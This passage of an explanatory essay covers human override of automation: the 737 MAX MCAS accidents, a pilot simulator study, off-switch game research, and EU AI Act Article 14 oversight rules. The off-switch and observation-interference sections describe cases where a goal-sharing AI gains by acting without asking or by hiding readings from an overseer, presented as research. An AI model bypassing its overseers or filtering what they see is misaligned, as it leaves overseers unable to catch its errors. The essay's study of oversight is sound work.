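Another option is to put the process into a safe state, one in which it can do no serious harm whichever reading is wrong. For a tank, this might mean closing both the inlet and the outlet, since closing only the inlet could let the tank run dry. The advantage is that nobody has to work out who is right first. But some processes have no safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and switching off a ventilator may kill the patient. Even where a safe state exists, this approach lets anyone who can forge a single reading shut the plant down.

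A third party looks at the observations afresh and usually has no stake in the dispute. But adjudicators can dismiss correct alarms, as some did in breast screening, and they need time that an operator may not have.

Of these options, only a new measurement adds evidence about the process itself. It does not help if the new instrument shares a fault with the old ones, if the danger develops faster than anyone can measure it, or if no result would change the decision.

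### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed all 157 people on board after the crew reported a flight control problem and, shortly afterwards, lost contact. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s.

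The MAX has a software function called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains that MCAS is meant to make the pilot pull harder on the control column as the angle increases, which the regulations require. It should never activate in normal flight.

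The aircraft has two angle sensors, but the original MCAS relied on only one at a time. An FAA review (2020) identified false data from a single sensor as the trigger in both accidents. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repairer had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and nobody noticed. The sensor's electrical circuit was working, so the computers treated the wrong angle as valid.

The pilots could see and hear the effect, because the manual trim wheels between their seats turn whenever the stabiliser moves. They were much less likely to see the cause. Boeing had intended every MAX to display a warning, "AOA DISAGREE", when the two angle sensors differed. But it had mistakenly linked the warning to an optional angle display, so the warning worked only if the airline had bought that display.

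A pilot could briefly stop MCAS from pushing the nose down by using the electric trim switch. MCAS reset when the pilot released the switch, and it pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the false reading continued. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

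Pulling back on the column did not interrupt MCAS either. On earlier 737s, this stops an automatic nose-down command, but the MAX suspends that feature while MCAS is moving the stabiliser, because MCAS is meant to work while a pilot is pulling back. Pilots therefore could not override the automation in their usual way when it was wrong.

Crews could use cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric trim motor, but they first had to recognise what was happening. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the official Indonesian report, which found that the aircraft's log did not mention a continuous stick shaker (a vibrating stall warning) or the use of the runaway stabiliser checklist. Recording these might have warned the next crew or the mechanics.

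AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming pilots would react within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. It quotes the official report's conclusion that the crew did not understand the malfunction or know how to resolve it. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the pilots' responses in the two accidents did not match Boeing's assumptions, and criticised the lack of clear guidance on how several simultaneous alerts affect a pilot's response.

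### Switching the function off when the sensors disagree

After the accidents, the FAA required software that compares the two sensors' readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the computers disable MCAS for the rest of the flight and alert the crew. Mechanics must fix the fault before the next flight. The separate "AOA DISAGREE" warning, which now works on every MAX, appears when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

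Many people who commented on the proposal, including the families of those who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, wanted at least three angle values so that the computer could identify which one was wrong. The FAA replied that the computer only needs to detect the disagreement, because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS.

The FAA's general principle is that if an aircraft needs a system at all times to fly and land safely, that system must still be available after a single failure. A system the aircraft can do without may switch itself off. An airliner in flight can't make itself safe by stopping, but it can safely switch off some of its functions. The same distinction could help an overseer of an AI agent, who might be able to suspend the agent's control of one valve while the rest of the plant keeps running.

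Some commenters proposed giving each flight computer its own sensor and letting the pilots choose between the computers. The FAA rejected this because one bad sensor could again activate MCAS, and because it would probably increase the pilots' workload and might require unreasonably fast reactions.

The comparison would still miss identical errors in both sensors. If a computer detects an electrical fault in one sensor, it ignores that sensor and lets MCAS continue with the other, which could then fail too. The FAA considers such double failures very unlikely, but the new design also limits their effects. MCAS can now activate only once per high-angle event, and it stops while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

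### Whether people notice in time

A rule that lets the human prevail is useful only if the human notices the conflict and understands it. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) designed an autopilot and used a formal model to find three points where the autopilot could change what it was doing without the pilot realising. They tested these on ten general aviation pilots in a flight simulator.

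Each pilot studied the autopilot's rules until they could recall them, trained for an hour and practised recovering from all three situations. The researchers also told them that they would face abnormal situations.

In the first situation, air traffic control told the pilot to level off because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The pilot's aircraft was close to its maximum speed, so the autopilot began climbing to slow it down. In the second, a gust pushed the aircraft over its speed limit and the autopilot disconnected. The overspeed alarm suppressed the usual disconnection warning sound. In the third, the pilot wanted to descend, but the autopilot levelled off because its speed protection conflicted with the target altitude.

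| Situation | Pilots who faced it | Noticed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs instead of levelling off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnects after a brief overspeed | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levels off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 |

In the second situation, the remedy was to press the autopilot button. The pilots took 3 to 37 seconds to make their first relevant move, and half took at least 18. Only one acted within the three seconds that the 737 MAX guidance allowed, although the comparison is rough because the task and the aircraft were different.

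The third situation shows that noticing a conflict is much easier than explaining it. Only one pilot reported understanding the autopilot's behaviour. The others thought it had failed, although it was following the rules they had memorised. No sensor was wrong, so a pilot who looked for a broken instrument would have wasted the time available.

The ten participants were light-aircraft pilots with less experience of automation than airline crews, and all faced the situations in the same order. Workload may also explain some of the difference between the situations, since the first occurred during a busy climb. Still, the results are evidence against relying on a quick human override, especially since the pilots had just practised the same conflicts.

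### Why an AI might wait for permission

An override also works only if the AI leaves it available. Researchers study this with the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the game, an AI can carry out an action, shut itself down, or wait while a human decides whether to allow it. The human and the AI want the same outcome, but only the human knows whether the action is good.

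Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6, and shutting down is worth 0. If the AI acts without asking, the average result is −1. If it waits, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which gives an average of +2. The AI therefore does best by waiting, as long as the human is rational and knows everything the AI knows.

That last condition often fails in a dispute over observations, because each side may have seen something the other has not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to this case. In its main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI can see whether the deletion program is a legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program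 is worth 0.

| | AI sees a legacy program | AI sees a modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Human sees version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Human sees version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the program. On version 1.0, running it would be worth −1 on average, so the human refuses and the result is 0. On version 2.0, it would be worth +2, so the human agrees. The two versions are equally likely, so the average result is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1.

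The AI can do better if it runs legacy programs without asking and waits for the human only when the program is modern. The human's best answers stay the same. The four outcomes are then +3, −1, 0 and +5, with an average of 7/4. The whole gain comes from running a legacy program on version 1.0, which the human would have blocked if asked.

So an AI that shares the human's goals may still do best by bypassing the human. In this game, the human reasons correctly but lacks a piece of information. If the AI could tell the human which type of program it sees, it could always wait, and the human could allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2.

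Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, there is a best strategy in which it always defers. Partial improvements can make the AI defer less often. In a variant of the example, letting the human see the full version number raises the average result from 1 to 4/3, but the AI waits less often under the best strategy. Allowing the AI a few more messages can also have this effect.

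The model assumes that the human is rational, that asking has no downside, that the game lasts one round, and that both sides know its rules and share its payoffs. These assumptions would often fail in real oversight. Garber and colleagues also question how common such examples are in practice, and note that payoffs may leave out part of what people care about. A person might accept a lower average result in exchange for an AI that never acts alone. An overseer who sees an AI act without asking also cannot tell from that alone whether it was trying to help.

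### When an AI withholds information to help

An AI might change what the human sees instead of bypassing them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies this with an AI that shares the human's goals completely. The paper defines an action as interference if another action would have the same effects and immediate reward but give the human more information. It finds three reasons why a helpful AI might still interfere.

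An AI may hide information because it has no other way to pass on what it knows. In one example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program. The AI knows which versions will work with the other software on the computer, but the person doesn't. If the AI can only remove entries from the list, it does best by removing the versions that won't work. If communicating with the person took no effort and had no limits, the AI wouldn't need to remove anything.

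An AI may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers of the same kind, and the AI makes them look like different kinds. The person's choice then reveals which kind they prefer, and the AI can use that information later. The AI no longer has this reason to interfere if both sides can communicate freely, or if the human is willing to use the choice itself to signal that preference.

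The remaining reason is human error. Suppose a person must choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the right setting's exact value, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. In their formula, the chance of choosing the better setting is eᵛ / (eᵛ + 1), where v is how much better it seems.

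With the summary, the better setting always seems worth its average of 4. The person chooses it 98.2% of the time, for an average result of 3.93. With the manual, the person chooses correctly 73.1% of the time when the right setting is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average result of 3.86. The summary's advantage is small and depends on this model of human error, which the study did not test on people.

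In a simulated shopping task with five products, Emmons and colleagues varied how much the AI knew that the human did not. When the AI knew nothing extra, hiding products only made the result worse. When it knew more, it did better by hiding more products, until it hid too much of what the human knew.

Hiding information doesn't have to mislead someone who knows the AI's policy. If they know that the AI removes only incompatible versions, they learn something useful from the shortened list. An overseer in a real plant may not know the policy, though. Suppose an AI believes that residue has blocked the tube gauge and hides that gauge from the operator's screen. If the AI is right, this steers the operator towards the correct level. But it also removes the disagreement that might have prompted a check, so the operator can't tell from the screen if the AI is wrong.

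It is therefore better to let the AI comment on the readings than to let it filter them. It could mark the tube gauge as suspect, explain why and leave the number visible. Emmons and colleagues point out that messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so comments will not remove every reason to interfere with the readings.

### What Article 14 requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that an overseer can decide not to use them and can disregard, override or reverse their output. The overseer must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

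The article gives the overseer the power to overrule the agent, but leaves open when to use it. An organisation could adopt any of the five default rules, provided that a person can still depart from it. The requirement for a safe halt is harder to meet where stopping is dangerous, and the provider would then need a fallback, such as handing control to a simpler system.

Gaube and colleagues add that intervening takes both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. Without both, people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it. For example, a stop button would not have helped the seven pilots in the simulator who never noticed they were climbing.

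Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

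Under this rule, either person can block a match, which protects people whom the system has wrongly identified. If each verifier wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1%. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, both will confirm 3.7%, so it matters that they work separately. The rule also blocks more true matches. If each verifier confirms 90% of true matches, independent verifiers will both confirm only 81%. The rule doesn't help with matches the system misses, since nobody has to check those.

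These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.
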